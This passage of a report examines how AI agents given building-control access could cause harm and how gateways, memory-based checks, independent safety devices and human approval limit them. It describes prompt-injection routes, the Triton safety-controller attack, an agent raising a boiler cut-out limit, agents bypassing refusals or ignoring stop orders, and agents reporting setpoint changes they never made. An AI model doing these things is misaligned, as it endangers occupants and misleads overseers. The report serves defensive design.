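Suppose a boiler's cut-out has one sensor, one switch and one fuel valve, and fails if any of them fails. Let λ be the rate at which it develops dangerous faults that nobody notices, and T the time between proof tests. Right after a test, the chance that the cut-out is broken is close to zero. After t hours it is about λt, and just before the next test it is about λT. The average over the whole interval is half of that:

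PFD ≈ λT/2

HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* gives the same formula for cases where repairs are quick and the result is small. If λ is 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, an invented but plausible figure, and the cut-out is tested once a year (every 8,760 hours), the PFD is 2 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 ÷ 2, or about 0.0088. The cut-out would fail about once in every 114 times it is needed, which is just within level 2.

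Engineers use the term "demand" for an event that requires the cut-out to act. If the ordinary controls let the boiler overheat dangerously once in ten years, the demand rate is 0.1 per year. Multiplying the demand rate by the PFD gives the rate at which the boiler overheats and nothing stops it. The table shows how an agent could change that rate.

| Situation | Demands a year | PFD | Unprotected events a year |
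| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary controls, yearly test | 0.1 | 0.0088 | 0.00088 |
| The test slips to every two years | 0.1 | 0.0175 | 0.00175 |
| An agent raises the number of demands | 1 | 0.0088 | 0.0088 |
| The agent also disables the cut-out | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, an unprotected event comes about once in 1,100 years. An agent could raise demands on the cut-out to one a year by doing something as minor as stopping a circulation pump to save electricity while the burner is still firing. The only sign might be one extra trip a year in an unread log. The cut-out would still catch nearly all of these events, but the risk would be ten times what the designer expected.

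The situation in the second row can arise without any access to the boiler. An agent that schedules maintenance could postpone the yearly test because the contractor is busy, which would double the PFD and drop the cut-out to level 1. This is another case of indirect reach, which a company would miss if it traced only commands to the boiler.

If the agent can disable the cut-out as well as raise demands, the boiler overheats unprotected once a year, more than 1,100 times as often as in the first row. Whether an agent can reach the safety device therefore matters far more than whether it sometimes disrupts the ordinary controls.

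These figures also assume that the test finds every fault. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* reports that real tests sometimes miss faults. In its worked example, a valve that gets a full test only every four years has a PFD of 0.032. Adding a partial test every three months reduces this to 0.015, but even constant partial testing couldn't bring it below 0.014, because some faults show up only in the full test. Similarly, a boiler technician who presses a test button that checks only the sensor won't find faults in the valve. In the illustrative failure rates that Lundteigen and colleagues use, the valve accounts for nearly three-quarters of the dangerous faults.

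### When the simple calculation breaks down

Multiplying demands by PFD works only if the demands are independent of the cut-out's condition. Suppose the BMS and the cut-out share one temperature sensor, and it reads 30°C too low. An agent acting on that reading keeps calling for heat, and the cut-out doesn't trip because it uses the same reading. IEC allows a safety function to share a part with ordinary control in this way only if an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable.

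The probability of failure on demand (PFD) also covers only some kinds of failure. IEC distinguishes random hardware faults, such as a worn contact, from systematic faults, such as a design mistake, and considers only the random ones predictable enough for statistics. No failure rate (λ) describes how often an agent will switch off a cut-out, because that is not a random hardware fault. The best a designer can do is make it impossible for the agent to switch off the cut-out.

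The formula also works less well when demands are frequent. HSE says that the demand rate multiplied by the test interval should be far below 1. With one demand and one test a year, the product is already 1, so the table's figure of 0.0088 falls outside that range.

If the agent repeatedly restarts the boiler and causes 500 trips a year, the rate of unprotected events can't be much higher than the rate at which the cut-out develops a dangerous fault, which is about 0.0175 a year, or once in 57 years, unless the extra trips wear it out. A working cut-out stops the boiler all 500 times, and somebody will presumably repair a broken one after the first accident. The simple formula multiplies the number of demands by 0.0088, the average chance that the cut-out is broken, and gives 4.4 unprotected events a year, which is far too high. For one demand a year, the formula is slightly cautious, giving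 0.0088 where the same reasoning gives about 0.0064.

Engineers therefore often rate systems that have to act more than once a year by their dangerous failures per hour. By that measure the cut-out is at level 1, although by its PFD it is at level 2. Lundteigen and colleagues point out that the current standard permits either measure for such systems but gives no guidance on which to use. They also show that relying on PFD can lead to absurd results. In their gas-flare example, a system with 20 demands a year would need about 36 proof tests a year, which would wear out the equipment it protects. They suggest counting each successful trip as a kind of test. A building owner could do the same, provided someone also investigates why the boiler keeps tripping.

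### The Triton attack

In 2017 attackers took control of the safety equipment at a refinery. Hart Energy reports that earlier accounts identified it as Petro Rabigh, on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. The plant used Schneider Electric's Triconex safety controllers. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017) explains that each controller has three processors that run the same program and vote on the result, and drops any processor that disagrees with the other two. This protects against a random fault in one processor, but not against a harmful program loaded into all three.

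The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes how attackers moved from a plant's office network through its control network to the safety controllers. There they installed malware, now known as Triton, that gave them complete remote control of the safety system. But the malware had bugs, several controllers detected an anomaly, and the plant shut itself down. Investigators found the malware while examining the shutdown.

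The attackers tried twice, in June and August. According to Dark Reading, the second version copied itself to other controllers within hours before it too triggered an emergency shutdown. The US Justice Department later charged Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a Russian defense research institute, but no court has tested the charge. In its announcement, *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns Targeting Critical Infrastructure Worldwide*, the department alleges that the conspirators designed Triton to make the safety system run unsafely while appearing normal.

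The controllers had a physical key switch that could have stopped the installation, because a controller rejects changes to its program when the key is in the "run" position. Dragos found that somebody had left the key in the "program" position while the plant was operating. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports that Schneider Electric advises customers to use the "program" position only while configuring the controller, and to remove the key afterwards.

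Turning the key after the malware was installed would not have helped. CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), which analysed the same malware under another name, found that an infected controller accepted the attackers' commands whatever the key's position. CISA thought it very likely that somebody had also developed a second component to disrupt the plant's ordinary controls, though none had been found. Together, the two would have created the situation in the last row of the boiler table, a dangerous demand with no working cut-out.

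The attackers could reach the safety controllers because the plant had connected them to its operations network. Dragos explains that plants do this to save wiring and to let operators see the safety system's readings on their usual screens. The FBI recommends keeping safety systems on isolated networks and using a one-way gateway for the readings. It also suggests an alarm on the operators' screens whenever a key is in the "program" position, an inexpensive measure that would have helped at this plant.

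Triton is weak evidence about what an office agent would do. The attackers were skilled and built their malware for one model of controller. Dragos thinks that causing physical damage this way would also require detailed knowledge of the plant and its other protections, and that forcing a shutdown is much easier. An agent is unlikely to carry out an attack like Triton by accident.

An agent might override safety equipment without any malware. Suppose a boiler's safety controller is on the building network, and an agent uses a computer with the software to program it. A facilities manager asks the agent to stop the boiler from tripping every Monday morning. The agent finds that the cut-out shuts the boiler off at 95°C, raises the limit to 120°C and reports that it has fixed the problem. In their guidance on AI in operational technology, CISA and its partners name the bypassing of safety processes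 as one of the main risks.

### What protects an ordinary building

The standards for formal safety systems are of little use in an ordinary office. Wood notes in *What is Good Practice for the Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems* that even the chemical industry has very little guidance on systems that don't have to reduce a risk at least tenfold. Buildings instead rely on devices that building, fire and boiler codes require. Details vary from place to place, but these devices are common.

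| Protection | What sets it off | What it does | Can an agent stop it over the network? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boiler high-limit switch | Water too hot | Cuts off the burner | No, if its wires go straight to the burner |
| Pressure relief valve | Pressure too high | Releases water or steam | No |
| Freeze thermostat | Air near a heating coil too cold | Stops the fan | No, if its wires go straight to the fan |
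| Fire-alarm relay on a magnetic lock | Fire alarm | Cuts power to the magnet | No, if the relay interrupts the lock's power supply |
| Smoke control | Smoke detector or firefighter's switch | Runs or stops fans and moves dampers | Possibly, if the BMS runs the fans |

The widely used American code for boiler controls requires an automatically fired hot-water boiler to have a high-limit control in addition to its ordinary control. The high-limit control must shut off the fuel and keep it off until someone resets the control by hand. The simplest kind is a thermostat whose contact interrupts the burner's electrical circuit. This thermostat opens the circuit at its own limit, whatever setpoint an agent writes to the boiler.

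Boilers also have a relief valve, which a spring holds shut until the pressure gets too high. It has no electronics, so an agent cannot send it commands. If the valve sticks once in every 100 times it is needed, and it is needed once a year, the boiler would reach a dangerous pressure only about once a century, even with the cut-out disabled. This strongly supports HSE's advice to prefer simple technology and to use different kinds of protection together. But a relief valve limits only the pressure, and water can be hot enough to scald someone at a tap while its pressure is well below the valve's limit.

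An owner has to check the if-clauses in the last column of the table. A thermostat that cuts off a burner directly is independent of the BMS. If the same thermostat sends a signal to a BMS controller, and the controller's program shuts off the burner, anyone who can change the program or override its output can defeat the protection. The two arrangements look identical from the front of the boiler, but an electrician can tell them apart from the wiring diagram, or by switching off the BMS controller during a test and seeing whether the thermostat still stops the burner.

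Smoke control is the hardest of these protections to keep independent. In a tall building or one with an atrium, fans may have to extract smoke from some areas and push clean air into the stairs. HSE calls such measures active because they have to keep running, and warns that they depend heavily on power and other supplies. Cutting the power makes a boiler safe, but it would disable a smoke-control system or the ventilation in a laboratory that handles solvents.

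Many buildings also use the same fans for smoke control and everyday ventilation. The International Building Code, the model for most American building codes, gives the firefighters' smoke-control panel priority over every other control in the building. If the installer enforced that priority with a relay at the fan, an agent can't interfere. If the priority exists only as a BACnet command in slot 1, another program could replace that command by writing to the same slot. An owner can test this by having a technician use the agent's account to try to turn off a fan during a scheduled smoke-control test, with the fire contractor present.

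### Doors have no single safe state

Building codes strongly protect against the most frightening door failure, software trapping people inside during a fire. The International Building Code generally requires that people can open an exit door from inside without a key or special knowledge. On most doors, the inside handle is mechanical and software cannot disable it.

A magnetic lock that a motion sensor normally controls must release on a fire alarm or power cut. It must also have a button near the door that cuts its power directly, independently of other electronics, for at least 30 seconds. A delayed-exit lock may hold the door for 15 seconds after someone pushes on it, or 30 where the authorities allow it, but not during a fire alarm. An agent that sends "lock" to every door in the building can't keep anyone in if the installer followed these rules, but it might if the installer connected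 the exit button to the access control software instead.

Independent safety devices don't protect against intruders, and some help them. A boiler with its burner off is safe for everybody, but whether it is safer to release a door or keep it locked depends on who is on each side.

| Situation | If the door releases | If the door stays locked from outside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fire in an office | Firefighters can get in | Firefighters may lose time |
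| Stranger in the street at night | The stranger can walk in | The stranger stays out |
| Attacker in a school corridor | The attacker can enter a classroom | A pupil in the corridor can't take shelter there |

In a dementia ward, unlike in an office, the danger may be that somebody gets out. Codes let some health care facilities lock patients in if the doors release in a fire and staff can open them. An agent that releases such a door when there is no fire puts it in the state that is safest in a fire, but a confused patient can then walk out into traffic.

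Releasing many doors at once can also be dangerous, even if releasing any one of them is safe. The IEC requires designers of industrial safety systems to look for states that are safe individually but create a new hazard when they occur together. Its example is several vessels venting gas into one flare system at the same time. The equivalent in an office would be a fire alarm that releases 40 magnetic locks in a building with one guard.

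This gives an agent or an intruder another indirect route to the doors, because anything that can set off the fire alarm can release the locks that depend on it. Those locks typically stay released until somebody resets the alarm, so a false alarm at 2 a.m. could leave an unstaffed warehouse open until a keyholder arrives. Owners should keep agents away from the fire panel's test and alarm functions and have someone check the doors after every alarm. They shouldn't disconnect the fire alarm from the locks.

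A better choice of lock removes much of the conflict. With a fail-secure lock and a mechanical inside handle, people can always leave, and the fire alarm doesn't have to unlock the door on the street side. Some doors can't work this way. In many tall buildings, stair doors must unlock from the stair side on a signal from the firefighters' command center, so that people on a smoky staircase can get back onto another floor. Replacing unnecessary magnetic locks on exterior doors would still reduce the number of doors that a false alarm, a power cut or an agent can unlock.

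### Harms that no cut-out prevents

Safety devices act on physical readings such as water temperature, which don't show whether somebody is entitled to enter a room. The onboarding agent's change to Ines's job title, for example, produced no abnormal reading. Neither would a visitor badge that works on every floor, or a schedule that unlocks the front door on a public holiday.

Medicines can spoil at temperatures that don't harm the building. Many vaccines must stay between 2°C and 8°C. If an agent sets a hospital's cold room to 12°C on a Friday evening, the equipment runs normally all weekend and the vials look unchanged on Monday. The usual protection is an alarm that calls a person. HSE typically assumes that an operator fails to respond correctly one time in ten, or one in 100 at best. If the agent can also dismiss alarms, as the models in Anthropic's server-room simulation could, it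 may stop the call from being made.

There is less time to respond when servers overheat. Suppose the equipment in a server room of 100 cubic meters gives off 20 kilowatts of heat, and an agent turns off the cooling. If the air absorbed all the heat, it would warm by about 10°C a minute. The walls and equipment absorb some of it, so the real rise is slower, but a technician who lives half an hour away may still arrive too late. Servers usually shut themselves down before they are damaged, but the company still loses whatever was running on them.

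The nursery in the earlier example has the same gap in protection. A room at 35°C is dangerous for a baby but far too cool to set off a typical heat detector, and the boiler's high-limit switch measures only the water temperature.

Owners can add protection in the few rooms that need it. A separate thermostat in the server room could start a standby cooling unit whatever the BMS commands, and one in the nursery could cut off the heating at 26°C, though it couldn't cool the room in a heatwave. Each thermostat needs its own sensor and regular testing, and each will sometimes act when nothing is wrong. A false trip in the nursery would leave the room cold until somebody reset the thermostat. In the refrigerated cold room, where shutting off the cooling would make things worse, the most useful addition is probably a battery-powered thermometer that phones two members of staff and has no connection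 to the agent.

CISA and its partners also want operators to cover AI failures in their existing safety procedures, including how to bypass or replace the AI. For the hospital's cold room, the procedure might be a card on the door with the correct temperature range, how to switch the cooling to manual control, and the pharmacist's number, so the night porter knows whom to ask before anyone uses the vaccines.

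## Whether command checks and human approval catch harmful actions

A thermostat won't trip when the wrong person enters a server room, so a harmful unlock command has to be stopped before it reaches the door. This could be done by a command gateway, which is software that checks each command against fixed rules before passing it on, or by a person who approves the command. A gateway works well on the cases its rules cover but doesn't stop harmful commands outside them. A person could in principle catch any harmful command, but in tests people have approved a large share of the harmful requests they saw, and in the largest test they approved most of them.

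### Two policies

Suppose the owner of the building with the nursery puts a gateway between the agent and the building's controls. Through it, the agent can request only a room temperature or a door unlock. These limits are invented.

| Rule | Room temperature | Doors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted points | Setpoints of 120 listed rooms | Front entrance, loading door, server room |
| Permitted values | 20°C to 24°C | Weekdays, 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. |
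| Maximum rate | 1°C an hour in each room | Three unlocks an hour at each door |
| Expiry | Four hours, then the normal schedule | Ten seconds, then the door relocks |
| Approval | None | A second person, for the server room |
| Stop switch | A key switch in the facilities office | The same switch |

At 10 a.m. a tenant complains that room 412 is cold, and the agent requests 22°C. The gateway checks the agent's credential and confirms that the room is on the allowed list, that 22°C is in range, and that it is only one degree above the current 21°C. The gateway writes the value to BACnet priority slot 10, which an operator can override using slot 8, then reads the setpoint back and logs the change. At 2 p.m. it writes Null to slot 10, which clears the value and returns control to the schedule.

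BACnet commands don't expire on their own, so if the gateway crashes at noon, the setpoint stays at 22 until somebody clears the slot. A stop switch that only disconnects the gateway also leaves old commands in force. In both cases, a small program on the building server could clear slot 10 everywhere when it loses contact with the gateway. Setpoints without a priority list can't be cleared with a Null, so the server would have to store their old values, or the owner could exclude those rooms from the gateway's control. For doors, the ten-second timer should run in the door controller, which can relock the door even if the gateway has failed.

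The second person should answer from their own phone, under their own account. If the answer came through the agent, a hijacked agent could invent it. *Agenra*, discussed below, also separates approval from the agent, which can request actions but can't issue approvals or change the policy.

### What the two policies stop

If a planted instruction makes the agent ask for 35°C in the nursery, the gateway blocks the request. It would allow the agent to reach 24°C by raising the setting one degree at a time, which is unpleasant for a few hours but not dangerous. The gateway blocks a request to open the server room at midnight because of the time, and the same request at noon would still need the second person's approval.

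The loading door is harder to protect. Suppose an email from a supposed courier asks the agent to open it at 2 p.m. The policy allows this whether the sender is a courier or a burglar, because the door is on the list and the hour is permitted. A ten-second unlock is long enough for someone to walk in. The owner could add a rule that the unlock must match a delivery in a booking system that the agent can read but not edit. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes a similar separation in a laboratory, where an agent ran a coating machine but could not alter or select the measurements used to judge its work. Nobody had deliberately tried to break that set-up.

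The list of points provides most of the protection against an agent's honest mistakes. The gateway rejects an "off" command for CR-4 because the computer room isn't on the list. It can also store each controller's temperature unit and convert 21°C to 70°F, provided the installer recorded the unit correctly. The gateway won't stop the agent from warming room 421 instead of 412, but the expiry limits the discomfort to an afternoon.

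Yang (2026), in *Device Context Protocol*, tested checks like these on a smart lamp, using 675 tool calls that five language models produced in response to adversarial prompts. The models had no permission to reboot the lamp, and the permission check blocked all 138 attempts in the test of that rule. The range check was needed much less often, because when a prompt asked for a brightness of 200, the models usually sent 100, the highest permitted value. An agent told to overheat a nursery might likewise choose a permitted 24°C, and nothing unusual would appear in the gateway's log.

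Yang also found that the first version of the checks let through every planted message that a model had copied into the lamp's label. Limits on the label's length and characters then stopped 118 of 153 such messages. Such rules generally improve this way, with a new rule added after someone finds a gap.

The closest test to a real building was on a working air-handling plant in Korea. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) gave agents a goal, such as raising a chamber's temperature by 0.6°C. Every command went through fixed checks on the permitted setpoint, its range, the size of each step, the hourly and total change, the time since the last command, and whether a person had recently changed something. Of the 61 commands that reached the checks in 14 runs, 25 failed. Fifteen were for a setpoint that the run didn't allow, nine exceeded the limit on total change and one was too large a step.

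Nobody had told the agents which setpoint they could change, so they had to discover the limits by having commands refused, which helps explain the 41% refusal rate. They still reached the target in 12 of the 14 runs, and every setpoint change went through the checks. Nobody was attacking the agents, so the trial provides good evidence about overreach and mistakes but little about hijacking.

### Commands that do harm only together

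Every command in the series below passes the first checks in both policies. Only the loading door's series exceeds the rate limit, which counts earlier commands.

| Series | Why each command passes | A rule that would stop the series |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unlocking the loading door every ten seconds | Permitted door and hour | Three unlocks an hour |
| Renewing a 24°C command every four hours | In range, with an expiry | One renewal a day |
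| Cooling all 120 rooms by 1°C on a hot afternoon | In range, with a small step | Changes in at most 15 rooms an hour |
| Reading a stranger's email, then unlocking a door | Both are ordinary work | Fresh confirmation after reading outside text |

The third series could overload the chiller or raise the building's peak electricity charge, though no single tenant would notice anything odd.

A gateway needs a memory to enforce the rules in the last column. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) constructs four kinds of violation in which every call is legitimate on its own, including one like the stranger's email. A check without memory misses all four, while one that tracks the order, history and number of calls catches them. *Sapien* (2026) is stricter and permits a call only if the whole sequence so far could be the start of an approved one. For the loading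 door, the approved sequence might be to find the delivery, check the time and unlock once, so a second unlock would be refused.

These demonstrations show that software can enforce such rules once someone has thought of them. There is less evidence about how well the rules work in ordinary use. According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the standard test collections mostly leave out approvals and times, so they can't properly test a rule such as "no unlock without an approval in the last five minutes". The paper also cites an attack method that combines innocent-looking tool calls to cause harm and succeeds more than 90% of the time.

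*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate with memory on office tasks. In the paper's example, an agent may email an auditor only summary totals. It copies raw invoice rows into a file, then tries to send the file to the auditor, an approved recipient. The gate records what went into each file, so it can block the message. Across 240 attack runs with two small models, forbidden actions went through in 110 runs without the gate and 13 with it. Completed legitimate tasks fell from 214 to 206 out of 240.

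That tradeoff is good, but it depends on complete records. When the researchers withheld some records, the gate blocked whatever it couldn't trace, and only 77% of legitimate tasks finished. In a building, a record might be missing because nobody documented an old script.

*Agenra* (2026) describes an authorization system with a mathematically verified core, but notes that a monitor can't enforce a rule that is missing from its policy. The proof covers the checking, but the owner still has to think to include a rule for the loading door.

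### Why the rules run outside the model

A rule such as "never set the nursery above 24°C" can fail if the owner writes it in the agent's instructions instead of enforcing it with a gateway. The model reads the rule alongside the tenants' emails, and an instruction planted in one of them could override it. An agent can also ignore its instructions without any attacker. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

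Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) treats prompt injection as a risk that no product can fully remove. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* advises designers to concentrate on fixed safeguards that use no language model and limit what the system can do, instead of only trying to keep malicious text out.

The gateway must also be the agent's only route to the building controls. If the gateway refuses a command, an agent that can run programs might send its own BACnet message instead, perhaps just to finish the job. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent then continued with another approach. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the limit. The building's firewall should therefore accept the agent's commands only from the gateway.

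Some products use a second language model as the checker, which handles unforeseen cases better than fixed rules but is slower and less predictable. *NOMOS* (2026) reports that one such checker added 74% to the running time of simulated airline tasks, while a check against fixed rules takes microseconds. The delay hardly matters when setting a room temperature. A better reason to prefer fixed rules is that an owner can read and test them in advance.

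Fixed rules take work to write, though. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed systems for giving users control over agents' permissions. None fully achieved all three properties they looked for: low effort for the user, formally defined rules and enforcement that doesn't depend on AI. The five commercial agents they tried mostly offered either frequent permission prompts or an AI reviewer that users could barely inspect.

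### Identity, logs and revocation

The agent needs an account that no person or other agent uses. If it uses the facilities manager's login, the gateway can't apply stricter rules to the agent than to the manager, and the log records the agent's actions as the manager's.

The log should come from the gateway, because an agent's account can be wrong. In at least four of Joo and Kim's 14 runs, the agent reported setpoint changes it had not made. One agent sent no commands for three hours and ten minutes while reporting five changes, four of them with invented confirmation readings. When it noticed that the setpoint hadn't moved, it blamed the plant. A facilities manager reading those reports might have called a technician to repair a working valve.

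A useful log entry records the agent, the person it was working for, the command, the rule that allowed or refused it, and the value read back afterwards. Neubauer and colleagues also recommend keeping the prompts and the model's outputs, which would let an investigator find the email that led to a strange command. Security Management's *Risk vs. Reward*, an article for corporate security managers, calls for time-stamped records that nobody can alter. The agent's account should not have permission to edit them.

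Recording whom the agent is working for also makes a stricter rule possible. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reports the NCSC's advice that a model should have no more privileges than the people interacting with it. Under this rule, an agent handling a tenant's email could change only the controls in that tenant's rooms. If the email came from a stranger with no rights in the building, the agent would be unable to change any controls.

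An owner who stops trusting an agent can quickly disable its account. If nobody remembers to, short-lived credentials limit the harm. Yang's protocol uses them for permissions such as unlocking a door. Neither measure undoes what the agent has already done, and the log is the best list of what to clean up. The agent's commands may still be in slot 10, a visitor badge it ordered may still work, and a program it wrote may still be running under a different login.

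### The same checks on staff records

The onboarding agent never sends a door command, so the owner also needs a check on edits to staff records. The simplest check bars the agent from entering a job title that begins with "Infrastructure", but this works only until somebody changes the directory's group rule. A better check would identify which door groups an edit affects and hold the edit if any of them gives access to a sensitive room. The most robust check would probably be in the door system itself, where a second person could confirm each new member of the server-room group, however they were added. An event on the calendar that unlocks the front entrance is also an unlock command, so the door policy's hours should apply to it.

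Checking which tool an agent uses isn't enough, because the harm may come from the name or number it enters. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, demonstrate this with a front door. A homeowner asks an agent to give their daughter access, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker has added text to that message giving a different ID. The agent's defense fixes its plan before it reads any messages, which stops the attacker from adding steps but not from changing the ID, so the agent gives access to the wrong person.

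The researchers' own system, SEAGENT, tracks where information came from and blocks sensitive actions that depend on untrusted sources. On AgentDojo, a widely used test of office tasks, attacks succeeded 39% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against one protected by SEAGENT. In another test, it wrongly flagged only two legitimate tasks. These results are strong, but they depend on people having labelled every tool correctly. SEAGENT also allows any action that no rule matches.

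This approach is hard to apply to an onboarding agent, because its whole job is to read emails and then edit records, and a rule that blocked every such edit would stop it from doing that job. Tools can also be mislabeled. Yan had a language model sort tools by their likely consequences from their names and descriptions, and it missed 14% of the tools that a user's rule should have blocked. "Change Job" doesn't mention a door, so I expect a model that sees only the tool's description to do no better.

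### What the approver sees

A person still has to decide whether to allow access to the server room, and the wording of the approval request matters a great deal. For example, changing Ines's job title to Infrastructure Coordinator might also let her into the room. If the request is only "Change job title to Infrastructure Coordinator?", it looks like routine paperwork, and the approver could miss the change in access that "This change will let Ines into the server room" would make clear.

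Hossain and colleagues tested whether people reject an agent's harmful requests, using 80 volunteers who made 960 decisions. Half of the requests were harmful. When the prompt described only the next action, people approved 55% of the harmful requests. When they saw the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps, they approved 32.5%. Adding a statement of the combined consequence lowered this to 24.2%, although the sample was too small to be sure that this last improvement was real. When the harm passed through several intermediate steps, stating the consequence made no difference, and people approved seven out of 30 harmful requests either way.

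Better decisions also took longer. The median was 33 seconds with the consequence version of the prompt and 16 seconds with the ordinary one. At 33 seconds each, a manager with 100 requests a day would need 55 minutes to read them, which is more time than most managers have for this.

### When the requests are many

The largest test of permission prompts used a coding agent. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An AI model used as an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

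Anthropic was arguing for its automated check, and the testers had no real project at stake, so they may have been more careless than a security manager would be about a door. But Anthropic's figures from actual use are consistent with the test results. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, though most of those prompts are presumably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. However, users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. People seem to consider a decision more carefully when it is large enough to think about, which suggests asking the facilities manager to approve tomorrow's temperature plan for a floor instead of thirty separate setpoints.

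Experience doesn't obviously make reviewers better at catching harmful actions. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between their earlier and later reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Some of this shift could reflect justified trust in better code.

Hossain and colleagues cite research going back to 2010 in which people came to accept consent dialogs out of habit. They also cite work in which explanations made people rely too heavily on an automated recommendation, unless the explanations also made the recommendation easier to check. False alarms create the same problem, because guards who clear as many as Nvidia's did at Voyager have good reason to expect the next alarm to be false.

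An owner can measure whether approval is working. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests recording how quickly people approve requests and how often they refuse, and occasionally inserting a wrong request that the system will block even if it is approved. For example, a building's gateway might send the security manager a request to admit a contractor who left last year. If the manager approves four of the first five such requests, the second person required by the door policy is adding very little protection.

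### When strict rules get in the way

Strict limits can stop an agent from doing what its owner wants. In Joo and Kim's temperature task, the limit on total change allowed a rise of only about 0.5°C, but the agent's goal was 0.6°C. In one run, the agent kept asking for more, and the run ended after five refusals in a row.

People also switch off checks they find tiresome. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking. A facilities manager who has to approve every small temperature change may well do the same, and the agent could then change the temperature in the server room, as well as in the meeting rooms, without approval.

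The usual reply is to set the limits according to how much harm a mistake would do and whether it could be undone. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and refers the rest to a person. For the example building, that might give these rules.

| Action | If it is a mistake | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
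| Warming a meeting room by 1°C | Somebody complains, and the command expires | The agent |
| Opening the front door for a booked visitor | A stranger may reach the lobby | The agent, with a notice to reception |
| Opening the server room | Relocking the door doesn't undo a theft | A second person |
| Stopping the ventilation in a solvent laboratory | People may be hurt | Never the agent |

The table only helps if the owner doesn't put everything in the third row. Yan let 35 people set their own rules for an agent that ran errands, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the agent went beyond its task and asked permission, they approved 67% of those requests, compared with 40% among people who had to decide about every action. Both rates overstate the harm because they include a phone call to an airport that nearly everybody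 approved and may have welcomed. Still, the people who had written rules were less protected than those who hadn't.

The best argument against waiting for human approval is that emergencies leave little time for it. In October 2025 thieves robbed the Louvre and left in under seven minutes. According to Security Management, guards took up to eight minutes to switch to the right camera, and the police arrived 30 seconds too late. An agent watching every camera might have saved those 30 seconds, but the only permission it would have needed was to raise an alert.

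Letting an agent control the doors is riskier. In *AI agents in physical security*, Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender describes the consequences of a mistake there as "a locked door, a blind camera, a gap in coverage during an active incident". An agent could prepare a lockdown for a guard to start with one button, which takes a few seconds if a guard is at the desk.

For equipment, the owner can often let an agent take the urgent action but not reverse it. For example, an agent might have permission to start a server room's standby cooling but not to stop it. If the room overheats at 3 a.m., the agent can respond immediately, and a false alarm only wastes some electricity.
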